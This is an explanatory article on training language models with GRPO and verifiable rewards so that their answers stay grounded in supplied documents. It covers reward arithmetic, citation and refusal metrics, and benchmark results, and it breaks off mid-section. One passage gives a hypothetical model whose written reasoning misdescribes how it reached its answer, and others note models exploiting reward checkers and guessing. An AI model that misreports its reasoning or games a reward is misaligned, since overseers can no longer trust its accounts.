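# Training language models to ground their reasoning in evidence with group-relative policy optimisation and verifiable rewards

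## What does it mean for a model's reasoning to be grounded in evidence?

In research on language models, an answer or a single step of reasoning is grounded if the supplied sources support it. These sources are the documents, passages or images that the model has available for the question, whether a user attached them or the model found them with a search tool. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a contract wants to know what is in that contract, so a model fails her if it fills a gap with a clause typical of such contracts, even a sensible one. Since 2025, a number of research groups have tried to train models to avoid this failure by scoring their answers automatically and making the better-scored ones more likely.

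A language model is a program that continues text. In the first and longest phase of training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, so that it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large collection of web pages, books and code. The parameters come to store many facts as a by-product, which is why a model can name the capital of Peru without being given a document. Researchers call this parametric knowledge, or more loosely the model's memory. It goes out of date, it is patchy on obscure subjects, and nobody can trace a fact in it back to the page it came from.

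Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual remedy. It finds passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. In a newer variant, agentic search, the model writes its own queries, reads the results and searches again before it answers. Neither method forces the model to use the retrieved passages, because what it learned in training also influences every token it writes. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala and colleagues, 2025) describes models that miss answers stated outright in the documents, cite the wrong document, or decline to answer even when the documents contain the evidence.

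Two main kinds of further training can change this behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example answers written by people or a stronger model, and adjust the parameters until the model tends to produce similar answers. In reinforcement learning, which needs no example answers, the model writes its own attempts, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number (the reward), and the algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The reward is verifiable when a rule or fixed checker, rather than a model of human preferences, computes it, for instance by comparing the answer with a known one. Most work on grounding uses group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several answers to the same question with one another. The reward's designer has to decide what counts as a good answer, and "based on the evidence" can mean several different things.

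### Truth, support, citation and causal faithfulness

Suppose a visitor asks a model when a small museum opened. The model has a price list and a history of the museum that gives the year as 1987, but the year in its memory is 1985.

Suppose the history gives 1987 as the year the museum opened, but this is a misprint and the true year is 1985. The answer "1987" is then grounded, because the history supports it, even though it is false. A model that answered "1985" from memory would be correct but ungrounded. The case for training a model to give the grounded answer is that a reader can open the history, see where 1987 came from and discover the misprint, whereas a correct year from the model's memory looks exactly like an incorrect one. A grounded answer is still only as good as its sources. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes factuality with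 respect to a given context from factuality with respect to general world knowledge.

Correct citation is a further property, because an answer can draw on one document and cite another. For example, the supplied sources might include a museum's history, which gives its opening year as 1987, and a price list, which doesn't give the year. "The museum opened in 1987, according to the price list" is fully supported by the history but cites the wrong document. "The museum opened in 1985, according to the history" is worse, because the cited document is relevant and contradicts the claim. A reader who sees a citation but doesn't check it will trust both answers.

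Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, often called a chain of thought. This reasoning is causally faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Suppose the visitor had added, "I think it was 1987." The model writes that the history gives 1987, concludes that the museum opened in 1987, and cites the history. Each sentence has support and the citation is right. But if the model was merely repeating the visitor's guess, and would have answered 1987 even with the history deleted, its reasoning misdescribes how it reached the answer. Reasoning can also be causally faithful when the answer is ungrounded. A model might write that the history gives 1987, but that it recalls 1985 and will go with its memory. If memory did decide the answer, the model has described the process correctly, but its answer still isn't based on the history.

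Researchers use the word "faithful" for both support and causation, which creates much confusion. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*, use it to mean support by the supplied text. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, separate the two, using "contextual faithfulness" for support and "chain-of-thought faithfulness" for the link between written reasoning and answer. They then propose three checks for search agents: whether each query follows from the thought before it, whether the next thought makes proper use of the search results, and whether the final answer follows from the last thought. All three compare one piece of text with another, so an agent whose thoughts accurately reflect the retrieved passages will pass the second check whatever drove its answer. That check is therefore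 best read as a measure of grounding, applied to a reasoning step instead of the final answer.

### How researchers measure grounding

The crudest measure of grounding is exact match. A program compares the model's answer with a reference answer, usually ignoring capitalisation and punctuation, and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A looser version accepts any response that contains the reference answer. Exact match takes little compute and leaves little room for dispute, but it only works for short answers, and it measures agreement with the reference rather than support from the evidence. If the reference answer is 1987 and the model already remembers 1987, it can get full marks from memory alone. Exact match tests grounding only where the document and the model's memory disagree and the reference follows the document. Some of the datasets below rely on such disagreements.

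Checking longer answers requires a method that can handle paraphrase, such as an entailment checker, which is a model that judges whether one text follows from another. Given the museum's history as the first text, it should accept "The museum was already open in 1990", which shares hardly a word with the original, and reject "The museum opened in 1985". It uses only the two texts, so it can't catch a misprint in the history. The most common checker in this field is the TRUE model, a large text-to-text network that Google researchers released in 2022 and trained on several collections of entailment examples. MiniCheck, from 2024, is a family of smaller checkers designed to test a sentence against a document. They take little compute to run, which matters when a training run involves checking hundreds of thousands of sentences.

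A general-purpose language model can do the same job under written instructions, which researchers call LLM-as-a-judge. Zhou and colleagues used one because they thought strict entailment was too harsh on searches whose motive is only implicit in the preceding thought. Their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also reads each retrieved passage with the thought that follows it and answers yes or no on whether the thought is consistent with the passage and responds to it. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) gives its judge, FaithJudge, examples of unsupported claims that people have already marked.

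Measured grounding can vary widely with the method used to check it. Zhou and colleagues measured how often the final answers of one search agent, Search-R1, were supported by the agent's last piece of reasoning. For the same answers to Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries, the share was 81% by substring match and 58% by the TRUE model.

For citations, researchers borrow two quantities from information retrieval. Citation recall is the share of statements in an answer that the documents cited for them fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that do some work, meaning that the cited document supports the statement alone or contributes something the other citations lack. Take the answer "The museum opened in 1987 [history, price list]. Adult tickets cost six euros [price list]." Both statements have full support, so recall is 1. One of the three citations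 is idle, so precision is 2/3. The usual summary is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

which here comes to 0.8. An extra sentence about visitor numbers with no citation would pull recall down to 2/3 and F1 with it. In practice an entailment checker makes each of these decisions about support, so citation scores inherit its mistakes.

Trust-Score combines several of these measures. Sim and colleagues took it over from earlier work and use it as their main yardstick. It is a plain average of three F1 scores:

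Trust-Score = (F1 for answer correctness + F1 for grounded refusals + F1 for grounded citations) / 3

Answer correctness compares the response with a list of reference answers. The citation part is scored as described above. The refusal part covers questions that the supplied documents cannot answer, for which the model should say that the sources do not contain the answer. A model does badly on this part if it never refuses, or if it refuses when the answer is there. Alongside the average, Sim and colleagues report the share of questions that the model attempts, which is useful because the average weights the parts equally, so a gain on one can hide a loss on another.

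None of these instruments measures causal faithfulness. Testing it requires an intervention, such as replacing 1987 with 1991 in the museum's history, asking the question again, and checking whether the answer changes.

### The datasets

Trust-Score's test questions come from four collections. ASQA contains ambiguous factual questions, where a good answer covers several readings of the question. QAMPARI contains questions whose answers are lists, such as all the films by a given director, with the items spread across many passages. ELI5 contains questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" that need explanations of a paragraph or more. ExpertQA contains questions specialists wrote about their own fields. Sim and colleagues exclude it from training to test whether the gains carry over to unfamiliar material.

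Untrained models fail on these questions either by attempting too many or by attempting too few. When Sim and colleagues prompted Qwen3 models (an open-weight family from Alibaba) to answer without written reasoning, the models attempted nearly every question, including those the documents could not answer. On QAMPARI the refusal score was 4.31 out of 100 and the citation score was 26.82. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, given the same kind of prompt, attempted between 1% and 4% of the questions. Llama would look better on a measure that counted only unsupported claims, but it was close to useless because it attempted so few questions.

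Three other datasets test whether a model can combine evidence from several places. HotpotQA contains questions that need facts from two Wikipedia articles, and its annotators marked the sentences needed to answer them. 2WikiMultiHopQA is similar, but it also draws on Wikidata, a database of structured facts, and includes the chain of facts that leads to each answer. MuSiQue combines two to four simple questions into one, and its designers filtered out combined questions that a model could answer by skipping one of the simple questions. Marked sentences and explicit chains are useful for training as well as testing, because a program can use them to check which passages a model picked as well as its answer.

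ConFiQA and FaithEval test whether a model follows a document that conflicts with its memory. ConFiQA's passages contain a deliberately altered fact, and the altered version counts as correct. Si and colleagues used both ConFiQA and a matching dataset with the original facts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, got 72.2% right with the true passages and 36.0% with the altered ones. The model probably answered some questions from memory, which helped with the true passages and led to errors with the altered ones. A difference in its ability to read the two sets is unlikely to explain so large a gap. FaithEval includes multiple-choice questions about passages that contradict common knowledge, as well as passages that contradict each other or lack the answer.

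### How well leading models stay with their documents

The best-known public test of plain document grounding is FACTS Grounding, from Google DeepMind and Google Research. Each prompt contains a request and a document of up to 32,000 tokens, and the model must write a long answer using only that document (*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, 2025). Several judge models then grade the answer in two phases. They first reject answers that do not do what the user asked, which stops a model from scoring well with one safe sentence. They then pass the remaining answers only if the document supports everything in them. Google DeepMind (2024) compared the judges' verdicts with those of human raters before settling on the judges' instructions. The second version, with new judges, appeared in December 2025 as part of a wider suite. According to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), Kaggle,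 a data-science platform that Google owns, keeps some of the questions secret and runs the tests itself.

The suite also contains a closed-book test of memory, and the two columns make an interesting pair. These are percentages from Cheng and colleagues, with 95% margins for grounding:

| Model | Grounding in a supplied document | Answers from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 ± 2.0 | 63.2 |
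| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 ± 2.1 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 ± 2.1 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 ± 2.1 | 76.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 ± 3.3 | 30.6 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 ± 2.3 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 ± 2.3 | 43.2 |
| o3 | 36.2 ± 2.2 | 57.1 |

Knowing more and staying with the document are evidently different abilities. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and cheap model, matches GPT-5 on grounding but scores little more than half as high on memory. Grounding also does not always improve from one release to the next. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on memory but 5 points lower on grounding, a drop larger than the margins of error can explain. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5 on grounding, though some of that gap may come from settings, such as how long each model reasoned before it answered. A low score can also reflect answers that failed the first phase, so o3's 36.2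 does not mean that it invented something in two answers out of three.

The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) recorded GPT-5.2 at the top of Kaggle's grounding leaderboard by late March 2026, with 76.17%. That was only about two points above Gemini 2.5 Pro's result the previous December, and roughly one answer in four still did not pass. Developers have released stronger models since, so the best systems may score higher at the end of 2026.

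Scores from the first version of the test are much higher and can't be compared with those in the table. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* page, which collects developers' self-reported results, lists 87.8% for a June preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, nearly 14 points above the table's figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The preview and the later release may differ a little, but the new judges probably explain much of the gap.

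## How does group-relative policy optimisation learn from a checkable reward?

Group-relative policy optimisation compares each answer's score with the average for all the answers the model wrote to the same question. Training then makes answers that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

### One training step

In the example of the museum's opening year, the supplied sources include the history, and the reference answer is 1987. Suppose the model writes four answers. In the first, it finds the year in the history and answers 1987. In the second, it ignores the history and guesses 1987. The other two answers are 1985 and 1990. An exact-match rule gives them rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, in that order. This is an outcome-only reward, since it depends only on whether the final answer is correct.

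The algorithm converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the answer lies above or below its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here G is the number of answers in the group, r_i is the reward of answer i, and std is the standard deviation. The mean of the four rewards is 0.5 and so is their standard deviation, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. (Some implementations divide by G − 1 instead of G when they compute the standard deviation, which shrinks every advantage in the group by the same factor.)

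The next step changes the model. A language model assigns a probability to any possible answer, and training compares that probability before and after the change:

ρ_i = π_θ(o_i | q) / π_old(o_i | q)

In this ratio, q is the question with its sources, o_i is answer i, π_old is the version of the model that wrote the answers, and π_θ is the version with the current parameters θ. A ratio of 1.1 means that the answer has become 10% more likely. The algorithm adjusts θ to increase the following quantity, averaged over many questions:

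J(θ) = (1/G) Σ_i min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Without clipping, the sum contains ρ_i A_i for each answer, and it grows when answers with positive advantages become more likely and answers with negative ones become less likely. The clip function limits how far one batch of answers can push the model. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced it because an objective without such a limit leads to excessively large updates. If ε is 0.2, a good answer brings no further gain once its ratio passes 1.2, and a bad one brings none once its ratio falls below 0.8. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms lets the objective still correct an update that has gone the wrong way. For example, if a good answer's ratio has dropped to 0.7, raising it still increases the objective. Every ratio starts at 1, so clipping only matters when developers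 make several updates from the same answers.

The last term is a penalty for drifting from a reference model π_ref, usually a copy of the model from before this training, and β sets its strength. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In practice the program estimates it from the tokens that the model wrote:

D = π_ref/π_θ − log(π_ref/π_θ) − 1

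The estimate is 0 when both models give a token the same probability, about 0.19 if training has doubled the token's probability, and about 0.31 if training has halved it. The penalty discourages the model from abandoning ordinary language for odd output that happens to satisfy the checker.

The original version of GRPO computes the ratio separately for each token and averages over the length of the answer, but every token in an answer has the same advantage. The sentence that quotes the history is therefore reinforced or discouraged as much as the pleasantry before it. Search agents need another adjustment because retrieved passages appear within the text the model writes. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, exclude the retrieved tokens from the calculation, since the model would otherwise learn to predict documents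 it never wrote.

### Origins, and the alternatives

GRPO began as a more efficient way to train a model on mathematics. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, derived it from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that most developers then used for reinforcement learning on language models. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict at each token how much reward the answer will eventually earn. The advantage then depends on how the actual reward compares with the prediction. The value model is usually about as large as the language model, so it takes a lot of memory and compute. The reward is also hard to predict when the language model reasons at length, because later tokens may revise or contradict earlier ones.

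GRPO replaces that prediction with the average reward of the group. This requires more answers per question, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64. The training raised its 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. However, a learned reward model still scored the answers during training.

*Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, replaced the reward model with a program that gave 10 points for a correct answer and none for any other. It named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The training algorithm was still PPO. Adding the reward model's scores to the verifiable reward made the results worse and noisier.

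*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) combined the two ideas, using GRPO with 16 answers per question and simple rules for scoring. One rule checked the final answer, another checked that the reasoning was inside the required tags, and the two counted equally. The first model trained this way, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for this stage because it had seen models learn to exploit the reward models' errors in long training runs.

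GRPO seems to improve on PPO more in efficiency and convenience than in the quality of the final model. When DeepSeek compared them on MATH, PPO did considerably worse with the usual value of one sensitive setting, but came close to GRPO once the researchers tuned that setting. GRPO's own settings also vary widely. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04, while *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so its penalty slowed the model's drift but didn't limit how far it could move in total. Jayadas and colleagues used the common clipping value of 0.2. The first reinforcement learning stage of R1 used 10, which allows a ratio of up to 11 and sets no effective lower limit, since a ratio can't be negative.

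Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids sampling during training altogether. It learns from a fixed collection of pairs, each with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l to the same question, and minimises this loss:

L = −log sigmoid(β log[π_θ(y_w | q)/π_ref(y_w | q)] − β log[π_θ(y_l | q)/π_ref(y_l | q)])

The loss falls when the model, starting from the reference model, makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) presented this as a way to train on preferences without reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the loss follows from the same kind of objective, a reward minus a KL penalty, whose best solution has a known formula.

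For the museum question, a developer could pair the answer from the history with the lucky guess and use DPO to train the model directly to prefer the first. A person or another model must first judge which is which, and the pairs stay the same while the model changes. GRPO draws fresh answers from the current model, so it keeps correcting the mistakes the model currently makes, but this takes more compute. In a comparison for *Tulu 3*, PPO with a learned reward model took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about 4 hours on one and scored slightly better. GRPO has no value model to train, but like PPO it must generate answers throughout training.

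### Why the lucky guess gains too

Exact match compares only the year, so in the museum example GRPO reinforces guessing as strongly as reading. Adding a bonus for an answer that the history supports favours reading, but GRPO still reinforces the guess. With a bonus of 0.5, the rewards are 1.5, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of about 0.65, so the guess's reward of 1 is above the mean. The table gives the advantages under this and other rules, on the generous assumption that a checker can recognise which answer came from the history.

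| What earns a reward | Read from the history | Guessed | Wrong | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the correct year | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| The same, plus 0.5 for support | +1.35 | +0.58 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| The same, plus 2 for support | +1.63 | 0.00 | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| 1 only for a correct year with support | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The guess is reinforced until the bonus reaches 2, twice the reward for being correct. Withholding all reward from unsupported answers discourages the guess immediately, and as strongly as the wrong answers. Both results assume that the checker treats the guess as unsupported. If the guess had cited the history, an entailment checker would have accepted it, and it would have received the bonus along with the supported answer.

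The effect of a bonus also depends on the other answers in the group. Suppose all four answers say 1987, two from the history and two by guessing. With exact match alone, the rewards are all 1, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the group. (The formula gives 0/0 here, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator.) Adding the bonus of 0.5 changes the rewards to 1.5, 1.5, 1 and 1 and the advantages to +1, +1, −1 and −1, so training makes the guesses less likely. A bonus of 0.01 would have almost the same effect, because dividing by the standard deviation rescales any difference to the same size. A small bonus for support therefore has the most effect on questions the model already gets right.

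Adding the same reward to every answer has no effect. If all four original answers earn an extra 0.2 for correct formatting, the rewards are 1.2, 1.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The mean rises by 0.2, the standard deviation stays the same, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1 as before. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the same cancellation holds for any group and any constant.

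They also work out how much a group teaches when each reward is 1 or 0. The update points away from the wrong answers and towards the correct ones, and the group's standard deviation scales its size. With k correct answers out of G, that standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, which is largest for an even split and zero when the answers all succeed or all fail. If the model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of such a unanimous group is

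p^G + (1 − p)^G

If the model gets a question right 5% of the time, the chance that every answer in a group gets the same reward, leaving nothing to learn from, is 66% with eight answers and 44% with sixteen. Bay and Yearick applied the formula for this chance to the recorded solve rates of 215,608 problems in Big-Math, a mathematics dataset, and found that 44% of groups of eight would provide no learning signal. Those groups take as much compute to generate as any other. Getting 95% of the update that a very large group would give takes 11 answers for a question the model gets right half the time, and 69 for one it gets right 5% of the time.

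The same problem may affect the training of search agents. Jayadas and colleagues trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters on MuSiQue, using five answers per question and three reward rules. Rewarding exact match gave the worst results in every comparison, even when the models were also tested on exact match. The other two rules gave partial credit for overlapping words. The best of the nine runs raised average exact match on seven datasets from 0.092 to 0.352. Partial credit can give different scores to answers that exact match would mark as equally wrong, so there should be fewer groups in which every answer gets the same score. That would explain the result, although some of the researchers' measurements during training do not fit this explanation.

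### How far training raises the success rate

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proved that under idealised conditions, and with rewards of 1 or 0, a model trained this way succeeds more often than the one it started from. If the model that wrote the answers succeeds with probability p, the advantage of a correct answer is √((1 − p)/p) and that of a wrong one is −√(p/(1 − p)). At p = 0.5, as in the museum example, these are +1 and −1. At p = 0.1 they are +3 and −0.33, so training mostly reinforces the rare success. At p = 0.9 they are +0.33 and −3, so training mostly suppresses the rare failure.

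Mroueh describes this as a weighted contrastive loss, meaning one that pulls the model towards some samples and away from others. If each round of training finds the best possible model for that loss, the success probability after round n is

p_n = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p_ref)/p_ref) · exp(−1/(β √(p_{n−1}(1 − p_{n−1}) + δ))))

where p_ref is the reference model's success probability and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The exponential is always below 1, so p_n is always above p_ref. The rise need not be steady. With β = 1 and p_ref = 0.2, the formula gives 0.75 after one round and then drifts back to about 0.68, which is still far above 0.2.

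The proof makes several assumptions that real training breaks. It leaves out clipping, keeps the KL penalty, and requires the reference model to succeed sometimes but not always. It also assumes that success probabilities are known exactly and that each round chooses the best of all possible models, whereas a real run estimates the probabilities from a handful of answers and takes a few steps with a limited network. Mroueh shows that the success rate ends up near the ideal value if the ideal process converges and the accumulated errors are small, but convergence is only guaranteed from a nearby starting point and with a large enough β.

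Mroueh's experiment suggests that the errors can be large. Training a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters on the school-level problems of GSM8K, with β = 0.1, raised its accuracy on the test questions from 21% to 37.5%. At that β, the formula predicts that a single round would raise the success rate to nearly 100% on any question the model solves even once in a thousand attempts. So the theory predicts the direction of the change much better than its size. Mroueh also tracked some questions individually, and the success rate hardly changed on those the reference model never solved. This finding is relevant to the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only strengthens existing ones.

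The most important consequence for grounding is that the formula treats a correct guess the same as a correct answer reached by reading the evidence. In Mroueh's ideal solution, an answer's new probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by a factor that depends only on whether the answer earned the reward. If half of the reference model's correct answers were guesses, half of the trained model's correct answers would be too, however high the success rate climbed. Real networks generalise from one question to another, so the proportion could shift either way, but an outcome-only reward does not favour a shift towards reading.

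### Several rewards at once

Rewards for grounding usually have several parts, such as correctness, citations and format. Most developers add the parts together and compute advantages from the total, which loses information about the individual parts. With equal weights, a correct answer without support and a supported answer that is wrong earn the same total, so they get the same advantage. *BalCapRL* (2026), which concerns image captions, proves that GRPO treats answers in a group alike whenever their weighted totals are equal. Adding the parts can also let the one with the widest range dominate the shared standard deviation, as *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) warns.

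*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes another way GRPO loses information, which occurs when it adds several rewards together before normalising them. In a group of two answers, totals of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, although the better answer in the second group met two criteria instead of one. GDPO, a method from Nvidia, normalises each reward separately within the group, adds the results, and then rescales them across the whole batch. The researchers trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools. Averaged over five runs, accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted outputs was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO.

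Normalising the rewards separately, as GDPO does, would do little about the lucky guess. With equal weights for correctness and support, adding the rewards before normalising gives the reading an advantage of +1.51 and the guess +0.30. GDPO gives them +2.73 and +0.42 before the final rescaling, which doesn't change the signs. The guess's advantage is slightly smaller relative to the reading's, but still positive.

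*Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) recommends the same separation because a format reward quickly reaches its maximum and then overwhelms the accuracy reward. That explanation can't be quite right for GRPO, since subtracting the group mean cancels a reward that every answer earns. Any interference must come from groups in which some answers still miss the format. Separate normalisation can even magnify the problem in those groups. For example, if one answer in sixteen has the wrong format, its advantage on the format reward is −3.87.

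Another variant, Dr. GRPO, removes the division by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced it because the division gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by answer length. With a single reward, the change may not matter much. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested Dr. GRPO on GSM8K with a model of about a billion parameters. Its accuracy was higher than standard GRPO's by 0.003 in one run and 0.018 in the other, no more than the difference between runs.

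Dividing by the standard deviation matters more with several rewards, because it lets a small reward count. In the group of four correct answers, two of them guesses, a bonus of 0.5 for support gives advantages of +1 and −1 under GRPO, but only +0.25 and −0.25 without the division. Liu and colleagues saw something similar in their tool-calling test, where the model trained without the division scored 0% on the required format, though its accuracy was close to GRPO's. They attribute this to unstable training, but the format reward's share of the update may also have been too small, since it ran from 0 to 1 while the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3.

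A method called DAPO discards groups whose rewards are all equal, to avoid wasting updates on them. Here the developer must choose which reward to filter on. Filtering on correctness alone would discard the four correct answers to the museum question, even though this is the group in which a small bonus teaches the model to read. Filtering on the total reward, which includes the bonus, would keep the group.

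Changing the weights is not always a reliable way to set priorities. Liu and colleagues trained models on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Keeping answers short was much easier, and halving the weight on length barely changed how often the models exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only when the answer was also correct had a clearer effect. With GDPO, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The last row of the museum table applies the same kind of condition to grounding, by rewarding the correct year only when the history supports the answer.

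## How are correct answers, citations and refusals turned into a reward?

A reward for grounding has to set how much credit a model gets for a correct answer with a wrong citation, and for saying that the sources do not contain the answer. Ground-GRPO, a training method from Sim and colleagues, sets a fixed score for each case. The balance between these scores affects how often a model answers, as well as how well it cites.

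### The scores in Ground-GRPO

Each question comes with a set of retrieved documents, and the model has to answer in statements that cite them by number. A statement earns 0.5 if it contains a reference answer. An entailment checker then tests whether the documents cited for that statement support it. The statement gains another 0.5 if they do and loses 0.5 if they don't. Suppose the model writes four answers to the question about the museum's opening year, all in the required layout:

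| Answer | Score for the year | Score for the citation | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987, citing the history | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 1987, citing the price list | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 1985, citing the history | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 1990, citing the price list | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |

The answer with the correct year but the wrong citation scores 0, the same as a wrong year, so training makes it less likely. In a group with only the two 1987 answers, the advantages would be +1 and −1. If a bad citation earned nothing instead of a penalty, the totals would be 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the wrongly cited answer would have an advantage of +0.30, so training would make it more likely.

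The reward still does not penalise some ungrounded text, including a lucky guess that cites the history. Statements without a reference answer score 0 whether or not the documents support them, so an invented sentence about the museum's founder does not lower the reward.

The program scores the layout before the content. The model must put its reasoning and its answer between four markers, and it gets 0.25 for each marker that appears exactly once, plus 1 if the whole layout is correct. If the layout is wrong, the program ignores the content, so a correct and properly cited answer with one marker missing gets 0.75, while a wrong answer in the right layout gets 2. Once every answer in a group has the right layout, they all get the same layout points, which cancel out, and only the content matters.

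Refusals enter in a second stage of training. A program measures how closely the answer resembles a standard sentence of apology, on a scale from 0 to 1, and treats anything above 0.85 as a refusal. Leaving out the layout points, the scores are then:

| | The model attempts an answer | The model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The documents contain the answer | 0.5, plus the scores for correctness and citation | 0 |
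| The documents do not contain the answer | 0 | 0.85 to 1, depending on the wording |

Sim and colleagues split the training into two stages because they thought that a single reward for judging whether the answer was there, finding it and citing it would be too noisy to learn from. The first stage uses 300 answerable questions, 100 each from ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5. The second uses 3,000 questions from the same datasets, half of them unanswerable. In both stages the model writes eight answers per question.

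### What the training changed

Sim and colleagues tested reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, and instruction-tuned models, which answer directly. Across ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5, Trust-Score rose by an average of 11.5 points for the reasoning models and 7.0 for the instruction-tuned models. The reasoning models improved on all three parts of the score, most of all on refusals (15.2%), while the instruction-tuned models improved mainly in their citations.

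Some of the instruction-tuned models failed in ways the average doesn't show. Qwen3-8B did very well, and its refusal score on ASQA rose from 41.97 to 66.67. But Qwen3-4B's Trust-Score on the same dataset fell from 58.19 to 55.53, mostly because its answers became less accurate. Llama 3.1 8B went from refusing nearly every question to answering all of them.

The refusal score averages an F1 for answering and an F1 for refusing. A model that never refuses gets 0 on the second, so its refusal score depends only on the share p of questions that the documents can answer:

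refusal score = p / (1 + p)

In the ASQA test set, 610 of the 948 questions are answerable, so a model that answers every question would score 39.15%. Llama got the same score after training, having switched from refusing indiscriminately to answering indiscriminately.

The results on ExpertQA, which Sim and colleagues kept out of training, follow a simple pattern:

| Model | Trust-Score before | Trust-Score after | Questions attempted before | Questions attempted after |
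|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, direct | 38.14 | 35.17 | 98% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B, direct | 39.05 | 60.92 | 99% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct | 39.55 | 30.23 | 90% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 40.74 | 46.35 | 82% | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 42.23 | 52.55 | 83% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning | 27.70 | 47.06 | 98% | 45% |

Every model improved except the two that didn't learn to attempt fewer questions, which got worse. By the formula above, about 31% of these questions are answerable from the documents, so even the reasoning models still attempted too many. An instruction-tuned model got the best result, which is a reason to be cautious about the claim that this training suits reasoning models better.

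GRPO's dependence on comparisons may explain why Llama never learned to refuse. Refusing earns no reward in the first stage, which contains only answerable questions. If the model then reaches the second stage without ever refusing, all eight of its answers to an unanswerable question get the same score, and there is no refusal to reinforce. The reasoning version of Llama attempted 98% of ExpertQA questions after the first stage but only 45% after the second, so a few refusals may be enough for the model to start learning to refuse.

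Training in two stages raised Trust-Score by an average of 6.8% over the second stage alone and 12.5% over the first alone. The comparison with the first stage isn't very informative, since that stage never rewards a refusal. The gain over the second is more surprising, because the first stage's 300 questions helped the reasoning version of Llama learn to refuse, even though refusing was always wrong on them. Without that stage, it still attempted 98% of ExpertQA questions. The first stage may have taught it the layout, without which a refusal gets no reward in the second.

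Sim and colleagues also removed the penalty for a bad citation. Both Qwen3 models then attempted close to 100% of the questions on every dataset, because removing the penalty raises the expected reward for guessing. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the refusal score on QAMPARI fell from 67.96 to 22.78, which is the value for a model that never refuses. The smaller model's Trust-Score improved slightly, perhaps because it had been refusing so little.

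### When guessing pays

Suppose a correct answer earns c, a wrong answer w and a refusal r. If the model's chance of being right is p, an attempt earns pc + (1 − p)w on average. This is more than r when

p > (r − w) / (c − w)

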